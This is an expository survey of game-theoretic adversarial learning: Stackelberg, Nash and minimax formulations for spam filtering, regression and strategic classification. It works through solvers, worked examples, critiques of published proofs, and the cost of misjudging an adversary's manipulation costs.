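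They also tested accuracy on 1,599 red wines, where the learner predicts a quality score from 11 measurements. They simulated a wine producer who wanted every wine below a threshold of 6 or 8 to score at that threshold, and who followed the cost function in the learner's model. The three exact methods had lower errors than Brückner and Scheffer's general-purpose approach and than ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights).

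### Least squares on a sphere

The spectral decomposition becomes expensive when there are many features. In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed it with a change of variables:

w̃ = 2w / (√γ (1 + α)) and α̃ = (α - 1)/(α + 1)

The new variables always satisfy ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so they lie on a sphere. The fraction disappears, and the learner's cost becomes a sum of squares in w̃ and α̃.

In the one-feature example with γ = 4, the sphere is a circle and the learner's loss is (w̃ - 1)². The naive weight of 1 becomes the point (0.8, -0.6), and the weight of 4 becomes (0.8, 0.6). The best weight, 2, becomes (1, 0), the point on the circle with the largest first coordinate. The point (0, 1) stands for an infinite weight. A search that starts at w = -3 still heads toward (0, 1), but on the circle it can pass through that point and continue down the other side to (1, 0).

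Each step of a solver on the sphere only needs to multiply the data matrix by a vector. The solver gets within ε of the lowest loss in time roughly N/√ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of non-zero entries in the data. For a fixed accuracy, the time is close to linear in the size of the data.

The method assumes that a best model exists, which is not always true. Suppose the only data point has a feature of 0, and both players want the prediction to be 1. Before manipulation, the prediction is 0 whatever the weight, so the learner depends on the adversary to move it. The prediction after manipulation is α/(1 + α), which gets closer to 1 as the weight grows but never reaches it, so no weight is best.

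In *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, Li and Liu (2024) analyzed the sphere method's errors theoretically, and they say this confirms that the resulting learner is reliable. The newest solver, in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, keeps two copies of the unknowns. It fits one copy to the data, moves the other onto the sphere, and repeats until the two match. On artificial data with 15,000 data points and 30,000 features, where nearly all entries were zero, it took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 for an earlier sphere solver and 342 for the cone program. With 90,000 data points, the earlier sphere solver was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the newest took 9.0.

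The proof does not establish the global optimality claimed in the title. The argument is that the solver converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum on the sphere, and that every such point is globally optimal. But in the one-feature example, the point (-1, 0) also satisfies those conditions, and it corresponds to w = -2, which gives a prediction of -1 and a loss of 4, the worst possible. In the tests on real data, the solver's loss was within one part in ten thousand of the cone program's, so it did find the optimum there. The cone program is still safer for a learner that needs a guarantee.

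All of these solvers take γ and the targets z as given. Computing time has fallen from hours to seconds since 2020, but the learner still needs to know just as much about the adversary.

### When there is no formula for the response

For most other losses and models, the adversary's best response has no closed form. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) uses a simulation instead. The learner simulates an adversary that starts with no manipulation and improves its attack on the current model in T small steps. The learner then calculates how a small change in the model would alter the final attack, and so the learner's own cost. It adjusts the model to reduce that cost and runs the simulation again.

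There are two ways to do the middle calculation. The backward method stores all T steps of the simulation and works through them from last to first. It takes about as long as the simulation but needs memory for every step. The forward method updates the derivatives during the simulation and discards each step after using it. This saves memory but multiplies the running time by the number of quantities the adversary controls.

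The difference mattered in their main test, which used 4,898 white wines with 11 measurements each. One brand rates wines automatically, and a rival alters the measurements of that brand's wines to push their ratings toward zero. The learner chooses only 11 weights, but its simulated adversary can alter every measurement of every training wine, about 36,000 numbers. The forward method was impractical at that size, while the backward method trained a model in 132 seconds on average.

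Naveiro and Ríos Insua compared this learner with ridge regression on test wines that the rival had altered. As the rival put more weight on lowering the ratings relative to the cost of altering data, the errors of ridge regression grew, while those of the Stackelberg learner stayed almost constant. However, the learner knew the rival's costs exactly and had simulated the same rival in training, so the result shows that the algorithm works and how much knowing the costs helps. The simulation wasn't strictly necessary either, because the rival had a squared loss and a squared-distance cost, and its response follows from the formula for the least-squares game.

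The method works with a wider range of adversary cost functions than the exact solvers do. The cost function can be any smooth function, provided that the adversary has exactly one best response to each model and that small improving steps lead to that response from any starting point. The adversary's actions must also be continuous, like changes to a measurement, because a simulation that moves in small steps cannot represent adding or removing a word.

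The learner's search is no longer guaranteed to find the global optimum. In the wine test, it converged from each of 20 random starting points, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it will converge on other problems. In the one-feature example, a gradient search that starts at w = -3 moves away from the solution, even though the example meets both conditions on the adversary.

### Adversaries with several best responses

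Some adversaries have more than one best response, so the learner cannot rely on a single predicted attack. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) allows for this, keeping Brückner and Scheffer's pessimistic convention for ties, and drops the requirement that the adversary's problem be convex. The adversary chooses how often each word appears in the messages it generates. A smooth curve approximates the jump between a word's absence and presence, and the adversary sets the curve's position and steepness.

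Their proof that ties occur uses an adversary that generates a single message, and shows that two different settings of the curve produce exactly the same message. The learner therefore has no reason to care which setting the adversary picks. Ties that affect the learner are possible when one setting generates many messages, but the proof does not show that they occur.

The usual way to reduce such a problem to one level is to replace the adversary's optimisation with its first-order conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions). In a non-convex problem, these conditions can also hold at points far from the adversary's best. Benfield and colleagues instead start from the requirement that the adversary responds optimally, derive equations that an optimal solution must satisfy, and solve those numerically. They acknowledge that the equations do not guarantee that the adversary is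 responding optimally at the solution, so the resulting model is only a candidate.

An adversary that can generate anything may also be unrealistic. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) give the example of a spam message warning that the reader's account has been compromised. They convert messages into vectors with BERT, a language model, and measure the similarity of two messages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A reworded warning had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and a loss of 0.869 for the sender. A string of random letters had a similarity of 0.735 and a lower loss of 0.443, so an unrestricted adversary would choose gibberish, even though it is useless to the sender. Their model therefore requires every altered message to have a similarity of at least δ to its original.

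This replaces a penalty on manipulation with a limit, which brings back the difficulty that Brückner and Scheffer had avoided. The equations have kinks where the limit starts or stops restricting the adversary, so the authors use a solver designed for functions without ordinary derivatives at such points. The limit also leaves the vector's length unrestricted, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. If any permitted direction has a negative score, the modelled sender can always lower its loss further by lengthening the vector, so it has no best response, even though such a vector may not correspond to any real email.

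The authors trained classifiers on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and tested them on later years. They did the same with genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories. Their restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both datasets. It also generally beat Brückner and Scheffer's model, though not on the emails from 2006. These results probably overstate the new model's performance, because the authors tried several values of δ and several numbers of messages for the adversary to alter, then reported the best classifier for each year.

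The right value of δ depends on how much real senders will alter their messages. Benfield and colleagues suggest measuring this from pairs of original and altered messages where such pairs exist, but they think a defender is unlikely to have all the previous versions of a spam email. They chose among δ values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 by trying each.

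## Does it matter who moves first?

The learners in the last two sections all commit first, and the adversary then responds. In the small game between the email provider and the spam sender, this order affects the provider's payoff. With the game's original payoffs, the provider gets 3 by committing to the tolerant filter and 2 if both players move at once. If the sender commits first, it knows that the provider will choose the strict filter whether or not it disguises its messages, so it disguises them, and the provider again gets 2.

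Each order also requires different knowledge.

| Who moves first | What the learner must know | What the adversary must know | Provider's payoff in the small game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Its own costs, and the adversary's costs and actions | Its own costs and the learner's model | 3 |
| Adversary | Its own costs and the altered data | Its own costs, and the learner's costs and possible models | 2 |
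| Neither | Both players' costs and actions | Both players' costs and actions | 2 |

The player who moves last has the easiest task, because it can see the move it is responding to. A learner would therefore not need to know the adversary's costs if it waited for the attack and trained on it. But in the small game, the provider would earn 2 this way instead of 3. In practice, the provider would also suffer any damage the attack did before the learner was retrained.

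### Retraining after the attack

The first formal treatment of the problem gave the learner the last move, though it still assumed that the learner knew everything about the adversary. The game in Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, has three steps:

1. The learner trains a naive Bayes filter on clean data, as if there were no adversary.
2. For each spam message that the filter would block, the adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that gets it through. It makes those changes if they cost less than delivery is worth.
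3. The learner works out how the adversary must have behaved and switches to a filter that allows for it.

A naive Bayes filter adds up a score for each word and blocks a message when the total is above a threshold. Suppose a spam message is 3 points above the threshold, the word "meeting" would lower its score by 2 and "agenda" by 1.5, and adding either word costs the sender 1. The sender has to add both, which puts the message half a point below the threshold. With many words to choose from, finding the lowest-cost set that gets the message through is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but rounding the scores lets the sender solve it quickly to any desired precision.

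In the third step, the aware filter works out which spam messages could have been altered to produce the one it received. Removing either word would put the message back above the threshold, so both words could be part of a disguise. If the message would have passed without "agenda", the filter could rule out that explanation, because no spammer would have added an unnecessary word. The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages for which this text would be the lowest-cost disguise, then compares the total with the probability that an honest sender wrote the message.

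Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know all of each other's parameters, including the value of a delivered message and the cost of every change, and that the adversary knows the trained filter. They admit this is unlikely in practice but think each side could usually make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier.

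The adversary in this game also believes that the learner does not know about it. It therefore chooses the best attack on a filter that the learner has replaced by the time the messages arrive, so the result is not an equilibrium. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) describes Dalvi and colleagues' model as a simultaneous game, but Dalvi and colleagues considered the Nash equilibrium and decided against using it. They thought its assumption that the opponent plays optimally was highly unrealistic, and there were too many possible classifiers. With only five words, each present or absent, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail.

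They tested the filters on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A simulated sender gained 20 for each delivered message and lost 1 for each word it added or replaced with a synonym. In a separate version, it lost 0.1 for each added character instead. The table gives the errors for a learner that weights a blocked legitimate message ten times as heavily as a missed spam message.

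| Sender's changes | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: legitimate blocked | Aware filter: spam missed | Aware filter: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Adds words, priced per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, priced per character | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Substitutes synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

The sender got every spam message past the ordinary filter by adding words, and the aware filter undid almost all of the damage. It also blocked slightly less legitimate mail than before the attack. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer would rarely send an undisguised message, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. These results are for a learner with perfect information, since the simulated sender had exactly the costs the aware filter assumed and did not respond to that filter.

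### When both sides keep responding

Dalvi and colleagues also continued the game over further rounds. In each round, the sender trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions, attacked that model, and then faced a new aware filter. The learner's average payoff kept alternating between two values. When spammers add words that are typical of legitimate mail, those words begin to appear in spam, and the next filter stops treating them as evidence that a message is legitimate. The spammers then drop the words, which become typical of legitimate mail again, and a round later the spammers start using them again.

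Repeated retraining can also make the learner steadily worse off. In the earlier least-squares game with one data point, the feature is 1, the learner wants the prediction to be 1, and the adversary wants it to be 0. If the manipulation cost parameter γ is 1, the adversary's best response to a weight w is to change the feature to 1/(1 + w²). A learner that retrains on the altered feature picks the weight 1 + w², which would make the prediction exactly 1. The adversary then responds to the new weight.

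| Round | Weight | Feature after manipulation | Prediction | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.0015 | 0.038 | 0.92 |

Each retraining would be perfect if the adversary did not change its behavior in response. A learner that kept the weight at 1 would have a loss of 0.25 in every round, the lowest it can achieve against this adversary. The game has a Stackelberg equilibrium at w = 1, but it has no Nash equilibrium in which the learner plays a single weight, because that weight would have to satisfy w = 1 + w², which has no real solution.

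This changes if a penalty on large weights, w²/4, is added to the learner's cost. The best weight for a feature of 0.5 is then 1, and the adversary's best response to that weight is a feature of 0.5, so neither player has a reason to move. Balcan and colleagues (2023) showed that alternating best responses can also fail in adversarial training, a common way to protect neural networks against altered inputs.

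### An adversary that commits first

Liu and Chawla (2009) and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011) made the adversary the leader. As Brückner and Scheffer describe these models, the adversary reveals how future data will differ from past data, and the learner then trains on the changed data. The learner therefore has an ordinary training problem and doesn't need to know the adversary's costs. Brückner and Scheffer object that this order of moves contradicts the intuition behind adversarial learning, because a real spam sender does not tell the email provider what its next campaign will look like.

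The objection is strong when a filter must be in place before the mail arrives. It is weaker for a provider that retrains every few hours, because a sender who has paid for a botnet and distributed a template is committed to that template for a while. Brückner and colleagues think a series of simultaneous games better describes a learner that can add each attack to its training data and update its model, presumably because each new campaign arrives without warning.

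In poisoning, the attacker moves first, so Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treat it as the leader. The attacker has to predict what the learner will do with the corrupted data, so it needs to know the learner's training procedure. The learner sees the data, but unlike the follower in an ordinary Stackelberg game, it does not see which part is its opponent's move. If the learner trains on all the data as usual, it responds as the attacker predicted.

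An attacker may also have to commit early because it does not know which model it will face. Gao and colleagues analyse an adversary that alters every image in a dataset before the learner picks a neural network of a given size. The solution is the most damaging set of alterations that does not depend on which network the learner picks. To find it, the adversary must know which networks the learner could choose and what loss the learner will minimise.

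### Moving at the same time

Brückner and Scheffer studied simultaneous play in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), before they developed the Stackelberg prediction game (SPG), and revised this work with Kanzow in 2012. The learner and the data generator have the same kinds of cost functions as in the SPG, but each chooses without seeing the other's move. A Nash learner treats the attack as fixed, whereas a Stackelberg learner accounts for how a different filter would change the attack.

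According to Brückner and Scheffer, playing the Nash equilibrium is the right choice for a learner under three conditions:

1. The adversary is rational and plays its part of the equilibrium too.
2. There is only one equilibrium.
3. The adversary has no information about the learner's model when it generates its data.

If the adversary deviates from the equilibrium, both players may do arbitrarily badly. According to the 2012 paper, both players must also know both cost functions and both action spaces, which is more than the SPG requires the sender to know.

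The second condition matters because players who aim for different equilibria may not reach either one. Suppose a provider accepts newsletters in only one of two formats, and an honest publisher must choose a format without knowing which one the provider accepts. Both are content if the formats match, so each matching pair is an equilibrium. If the provider expects one equilibrium and the publisher expects the other, the provider rejects the newsletter, although both have acted rationally.

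Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties on large weights and on changes to the data are strongly convex, and the action spaces are bounded, closed and convex. To prove that the equilibrium is unique, they also assume that the two players' losses have the same curvature at every score. They call this a crucial restriction because it limits the motives that the learner can attribute to the adversary. The logistic losses described earlier satisfy this restriction.

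The uniqueness guarantees also need the penalties to be large enough. In Nash logistic regression with equal weights on all messages, a sufficient condition is λρ ≥ 1, where λ is the strength of the learner's penalty on large weights and ρ is the strength of the adversary's penalty for changing messages. When ρ is small, meeting this condition requires a large λ, which keeps the learner's weights small. With only a lower bound on ρ, the learner can still guarantee uniqueness by choosing λ large enough for that bound. Finding the equilibrium, however, requires a value for ρ, which proved hard to estimate from old mail.

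Kanzow discovered a flaw in the proof of the 2009 version of this theorem. The proof split a matrix into a sum of two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and -8.

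The revised condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests on samples of 400 emails, the two algorithms always found the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when λρ was as low as a quarter of the bound. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

Another of their experiments shows what a learner loses by preparing for an attack that may not come. The learner trained either ordinary logistic regression or the Nash version, and the simulated sender either left its mail unchanged or made the changes that the equilibrium prescribes. The table gives the average F-measures over 100 repetitions. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the probability of an attack above which the Nash filter has the higher average.

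| Collection | No attack: ordinary | No attack: Nash | Attack: ordinary | Attack: Nash | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | about 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | about 14% |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | about 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | about 14% |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter loses more without an attack than it gains under one, so it is worth using only if an attack is likely. The break-even figures are rough, especially for TREC 2007, where the differences are close to the rounding error. They also depend on the sender playing the equilibrium strategy. A sender who could see the ordinary filter might find a more damaging attack on it, and the Nash filter would then be worth using at a lower probability of attack.

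It is less clear whether simultaneous play describes spam filtering well. Brückner and Scheffer argued in 2011 that an adversary who probes the filter breaks the third condition. A year later, Brückner and colleagues called the Stackelberg assumption "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences. Both points are reasonable, and a typical spammer probably sees part of the filter. The earlier comparison of the two kinds of filter on real mail cannot settle the question, because no sender had seen either filter.

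### Preparing for the worst instead of knowing the costs

All the learners so far that anticipate an attack need to know what the adversary wants. A learner can do without that knowledge if it is willing to prepare for the worst. Let A be the set of manipulations open to the adversary. Whatever the adversary's costs are, it has to choose some a in A, so

L(w, a) ≤ max over a′ in A of L(w, a′)

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the learner's loss that does not involve C, the adversary's cost function. A minimax learner chooses the w that minimizes this bound, which requires knowing its own costs and the set A. The bound holds even if the adversary is irrational or makes mistakes, but not if the attack is outside A.

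In the small game, the worst payoff is 2 for the strict filter and 1 for the tolerant one, so a minimax provider picks the strict filter. If the provider's information is right and the sender has the original payoffs, the provider gets 2, when committing to the tolerant filter would have earned 3. If the information is wrong and the sender's true payoff for plain writing is -1, the minimax provider still gets 2, while the provider that trusted the information got 1.

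Adversarial training is the best-known method of this kind. It grew out of the discovery that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. The learner chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x̄ with ‖x̄ - x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x̄, y) ]

For each training image x with label y, the method looks for the altered image x̄ within a distance ε of x that gives the network the highest loss. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Gao and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the learner leads. The learner's only assumption about the adversary is ε, which in effect defines a cost function that assigns zero cost to changes within that distance and infinite cost to larger ones.

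Their main theorem is that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium for neural networks of a fixed size. It requires a continuous loss and a limit on the size of each parameter. The limit rules out cases like the one in the last section, where a larger weight was always slightly better, so no best weight existed. If the players move simultaneously, the game generally has no Nash equilibrium for networks of a fixed size unless the players randomise. The theorem guarantees that a best network exists, but not that training will find it.

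This caution can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered data. Gao and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The larger network classified 72.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 40.1 per cent under attack. They then trained it further on unaltered images, allowing the parameters to change by at most 3 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose to 75.4 per cent and its accuracy under attack stayed at 40.1 per cent, so some of the lost accuracy was avoidable. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 images, so these may be results on the training data, and the gain on new images could be different.

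### What the zero-sum game leaves out

The learner wants few errors, but the number of errors changes in jumps as the parameters change, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. Training therefore uses a smoother surrogate, usually cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the true class. In the zero-sum game, the adversary tries to maximise the same surrogate, which can lead it to choose an attack that causes no error. Suppose a network scores each of three classes and picks the class with the highest score, and the adversary can produce either of two altered images.

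| | Score of true class | Score of second class | Score of third class | Cross-entropy | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.03 | No |
| Image B | 1 | 1.1 | -5 | 0.75 | Yes |

An adversary who wants an error chooses image B, but the adversary in the zero-sum game chooses image A because that image has the higher cross-entropy. The learner therefore trains against an attack that would not have caused an error.

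The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, corrects the adversary's choice. It is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, so it is positive exactly when the network makes an error. It is -0.1 for image A and 0.1 for image B. Gao and colleagues claim that adversarial training with this loss yields the network with the highest accuracy under attack among all networks of the same structure.

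Their proof shows that the adversary's best response under the margin loss causes an error whenever any permitted change can. It then assumes that the learner's best choice under the margin loss also minimizes errors, which is not true in general. A counterexample has one legitimate message with a single feature of 0.2 and two spam messages with features of 0.4 and 0.6. The adversary can move each feature by up to 0.05. The filter is a one-layer network that blocks a message when wx + b is positive, where w and b must lie between -1 and 1. With w = 1 and b = -0.3, it classifies all three messages correctly under any attack, and its average margin loss is -0.12. With w = 1 and b = 1, it blocks everything, including the legitimate message, but its average margin loss is -0.55, the lowest possible. The large margins on the spam outweigh the error on the legitimate message, so the learner's equilibrium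 choice is the filter that makes an error, and the theorem cannot hold as stated.

The two players need different objectives. The adversary should maximise the margin loss because it is looking for errors. The learner does better with a loss that levels off once a message is safely on the right side of the boundary, as cross-entropy does, because the learner then has less reason to accept an error on one message to gain a larger margin on another. Robey and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that the game should be non-zero-sum when the usual surrogate loss is used. The learner still doesn't need to know a real attacker's costs, because it prepares for any attack within the set. The separate objective only makes the simulated adversary better at finding the attacks that cause errors.

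### Randomised models

Committing first earned the provider an extra payoff of 1 in the small game, but it can never help in a zero-sum game, where the leader has no common interest with the follower to exploit and committing only gives away information. Gao and colleagues prove that in adversarial training on a finite dataset, the learner's equilibrium loss is at least as high when the learner leads as when both players move at once. The loss is lowest, or tied for lowest, when the adversary leads.

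They illustrate this with a two-by-two game, which can be restated in terms of spam. A provider chooses between two filters, and a sender chooses between two tactics. Each entry in the payoff table is the share of spam that gets through.

| | First tactic | Second tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Filter B | 0 | 1 |

If the provider commits to either filter, the sender picks the tactic that defeats it and all the spam gets through. If the sender commits first, it chooses the second tactic, the provider responds with filter A, and half the spam gets through. When they move at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both randomise in equilibrium. The provider uses filter A for two thirds of messages and filter B for the rest, and two thirds of the spam gets through under either tactic.

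Now suppose the provider moves first but commits to those probabilities instead of to one filter. The sender knows that filter A will check two thirds of messages, but not which filter will check each message. Two thirds of the spam still gets through, the same as in simultaneous play, so the provider no longer loses anything by moving first. If both players can randomise freely, the order of moves does not change the value of a finite zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, randomising can add to the leader's advantage, as it did when the provider raised its payoff from 3 to almost 3.5 by applying the strict filter to nearly half of all messages.

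Pinot and colleagues (2020) found that a simultaneous game between a classifier and an adversary has no Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies, and that randomised classifiers are more robust. Meunier and colleagues (2021) proved that equilibria exist when both players can randomise. Gao and colleagues object that such results assume players who choose among probability distributions, while people who deploy neural networks normally use a single network. But they accept that randomising is more powerful for networks of a fixed size, and call for practical ways to do it.

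The benefit disappears if the adversary learns the outcome of the random draw before it acts. If the sender in the example could tell which filter would check its next message, it would always pick the tactic that gets past that filter, and all of its spam would get through again.

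## What happens if the learner is wrong about the adversary's costs?

In the earlier one-feature least-squares game, the learner wants a prediction of 1 and the adversary wants 0. A learner that believes the price of manipulation, γ, is 4 commits to a weight of 2. The table compares its loss at three true prices with the loss of a naive learner, which ignores the adversary and uses a weight of 1.

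| True γ | Prediction with w = 2 | Loss with w = 2 | Loss with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.003 |

The learner expects the adversary to cut the feature to 0.5. If γ is really 1, the adversary cuts it to 0.2 and the prediction falls short of its target. If γ is 16, the adversary cuts it only to 0.8, and the doubled weight pushes the prediction well above the target. In both cases the learner would have done better by ignoring the adversary and using a weight of 1. The weight of 2 is better only if the true γ lies between 2 and about 5.5, which means the learner must overestimate γ by less than a factor of two or underestimate it by less than a factor of about 1.4.

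Suppose instead that the learner knows only that γ is either 1 or 16, and picks the weight with the smallest worst-case loss. That weight is 1, and its worst-case loss is 0.25. No other weight has a lower worst-case loss, because 0.25 is the lowest loss that any weight achieves when γ is 1. The cautious choice matches the naive weight here only because the best weight against γ = 1 happens to be 1.

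### Committing once without knowing the costs

A learner that can deploy many models may learn people's costs by watching how they react. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies strategic classification when the learner gets only one attempt, for example because it is setting a financial regulation or because a single bad round would do serious harm. For example, a bank might approve applicants whose score s = w·x is zero or more, where x includes a constant that sets the threshold. Approval is worth u to every applicant.

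Changing one's features from x to x′ costs

c(x, x′) = φ(‖Σ^½(x′ - x)‖)

Here φ is any function that never decreases, ‖·‖ is any norm, and Σ is a positive definite matrix that holds the prices. In the simplest case, Σ is diagonal and has one price σⱼ for each feature. An applicant changes features only if this turns a rejection into an approval and costs less than u. Let u* be the greatest price-weighted distance that an applicant would pay to move. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the most that anyone can gain in score is then

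G = u* √(Σⱼ wⱼ²/σⱼ)

Suppose u* = 1 and there are two features, each with weight 1. The possible gain is 1.41 if both features have a cost of 1, and it rises to 2.24 if the second feature's cost is only 0.25. The general formula replaces the square root with the dual norm of w, which measures how much people can change the score at a given cost.

A bank that knows G can undo the manipulation completely by raising its threshold by G. Everyone who would have passed the old threshold honestly can still reach the new one, and nobody else can. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove this in general and conclude that manipulation need not reduce accuracy when costs are known. Applicants still bear the costs of their changes.

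### Two costs that no single guess can serve

Their first theorem concerns a learner that trains for one cost and meets another. Take any two different cost matrices and any number ε between 0 and one half. There is then a distribution of applicants for which each cost has its own perfect classifier, but

1. any classifier that is perfect under the first cost has an error rate of ε under the second, and
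2. any classifier that is perfect under the second cost has an error rate of 1 - ε under the first.

The second clause of the theorem, as printed, mentions the second cost twice, but the end of the proof shows that the errors in that clause occur under the first cost.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that applicants who would repay start with a score of 1 and those who would default start with -1. Everyone can raise their score by up to 4 under the first cost, but only by up to 1 under the second. To approve only the applicants who would repay, the bank needs a threshold above 3 and no higher than 5 under the first cost, and above 0 and no higher than 2 under the second. These ranges do not overlap. If the bank sets the threshold at 4 and the second cost is the true one, it rejects everyone, and its error rate is the share of applicants who would repay, ε. If it sets the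 threshold at 1 and the first cost is the true one, it approves everyone, and its error rate is the share who would default, 1 - ε.

The theorem holds for arbitrarily small differences in cost, but its proof picks the applicants to fit the difference. If people could raise their scores by 1.03 under one cost and 1.00 under the other, the proof would put the two groups at about 0.01 and -0.01. Real applicants' scores are usually spread out, so an error of 0.03 in the threshold affects only the few who end up that close to it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that the result survives small changes to the distribution. Even so, the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all data, and gives little idea of how much harm a wrong cost does on a typical dataset.

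The case also suggests that the bank should consider more than one possible cost when it chooses a threshold. If the two groups start at 2 and -2, a threshold of 2.5 classifies everyone correctly under both costs. A threshold of 4 does equally well under the first cost but rejects everyone under the second. A bank that considers only the first cost has no reason to prefer 2.5 to 4.

### The damage on bell-shaped data

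The second theorem uses more ordinary data. Half the applicants are good and half are bad, and the features of each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Let m be the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, and e the learner's error in predicting how far people will move along the line joining the centres, both in standard deviations. The best classifier for the wrong cost then has the right direction but the wrong threshold, and its error rate exceeds the lowest possible by

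Φ(m) - ½[Φ(m - e) + Φ(m + e)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table works this out for m = 2, where even a learner that knows the cost misclassifies 2.3 per cent of applicants.

| Error in predicted movement, e | Added error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 46.6 |

Small mistakes about movement do little harm on these data, and halving a small mistake cuts the harm to about a quarter. The harm from large mistakes approaches 50 points, because the learner then gets one whole group wrong. The formula depends only on the size of the mistake, so overestimating and underestimating movement do equal harm. A bank that expects too much manipulation turns away good applicants who cannot reach its threshold, and one that expects too little accepts as many bad applicants.

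Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld are more pessimistic. They conclude that a slightly incorrect cost can be very harmful even here, because movement depends on the inverse of the price. If a feature's price is 0.01 and u* is 1, people can move it by 10, but a learner that believes the price is 0.04 expects them to move it by 5. The same error of 0.03 on a price of 1 changes the expected movement by only about 0.015. However, an error of 0.03 on a price of 0.01 is not slight, since it makes the learner's estimate four times the true price. In practice, a learner should take the most care over the features with the lowest prices.

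Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn against always assuming, as a precaution, that manipulation costs are low, because some manipulation helps the learner. A good applicant whom the bank would wrongly reject can correct the mistake by changing features, but if the bank sets its threshold for applicants who can change their features a lot, that applicant cannot reach it. Preparing for the strongest adversary can also increase the learner's loss in the least-squares game. If γ could be anything from 4 to 16, a learner that prepares this way uses a weight of 2 and loses 0.36 when γ is 16, while a weight of 1.2 keeps the loss below 0.014 over the whole range.

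### Training against a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose a four-part remedy that trains for a set of costs and minimises the worst loss across that set.

1. The learner writes down an uncertainty set, which gives each feature's price a lower and an upper bound. The set should contain the true cost.

2. It measures errors by the strategic hinge loss, max(0, 1 - y(s + G)), where y is +1 for good applicants and -1 for bad ones. The ordinary hinge loss on people's altered features is hard to minimise, because an applicant suddenly moves when the threshold comes within reach. The strategic version avoids the jump by giving everyone the largest possible gain G. Its average is never below the true error rate.

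3. It adds a penalty λG, which is called dual-norm regularisation. Without it, the loss on good applicants contains -G, which makes the problem non-convex. If λ equals the share of good applicants, the penalty in effect adds G to each good applicant's loss, and max(0, 1 - s - G) + G equals max(G, 1 - s). This is the larger of two convex functions of w, so it is convex too. An ordinary penalty on the length of w would have to be much stronger if any feature were cheap to change.

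4. It alternates between finding the cost in the set that gives the current classifier its highest loss, and adjusting the classifier to lower the loss under that cost.

After T rounds, the gap between the classifier's worst-case loss and the lowest possible one is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. A second algorithm works on small random batches of data and is almost as fast. It keeps a list of costs from high to low and gives more weight to those on which the classifier does badly. The guarantee covers every cost in the set, so it still holds if the true cost changes after deployment but stays in the set.

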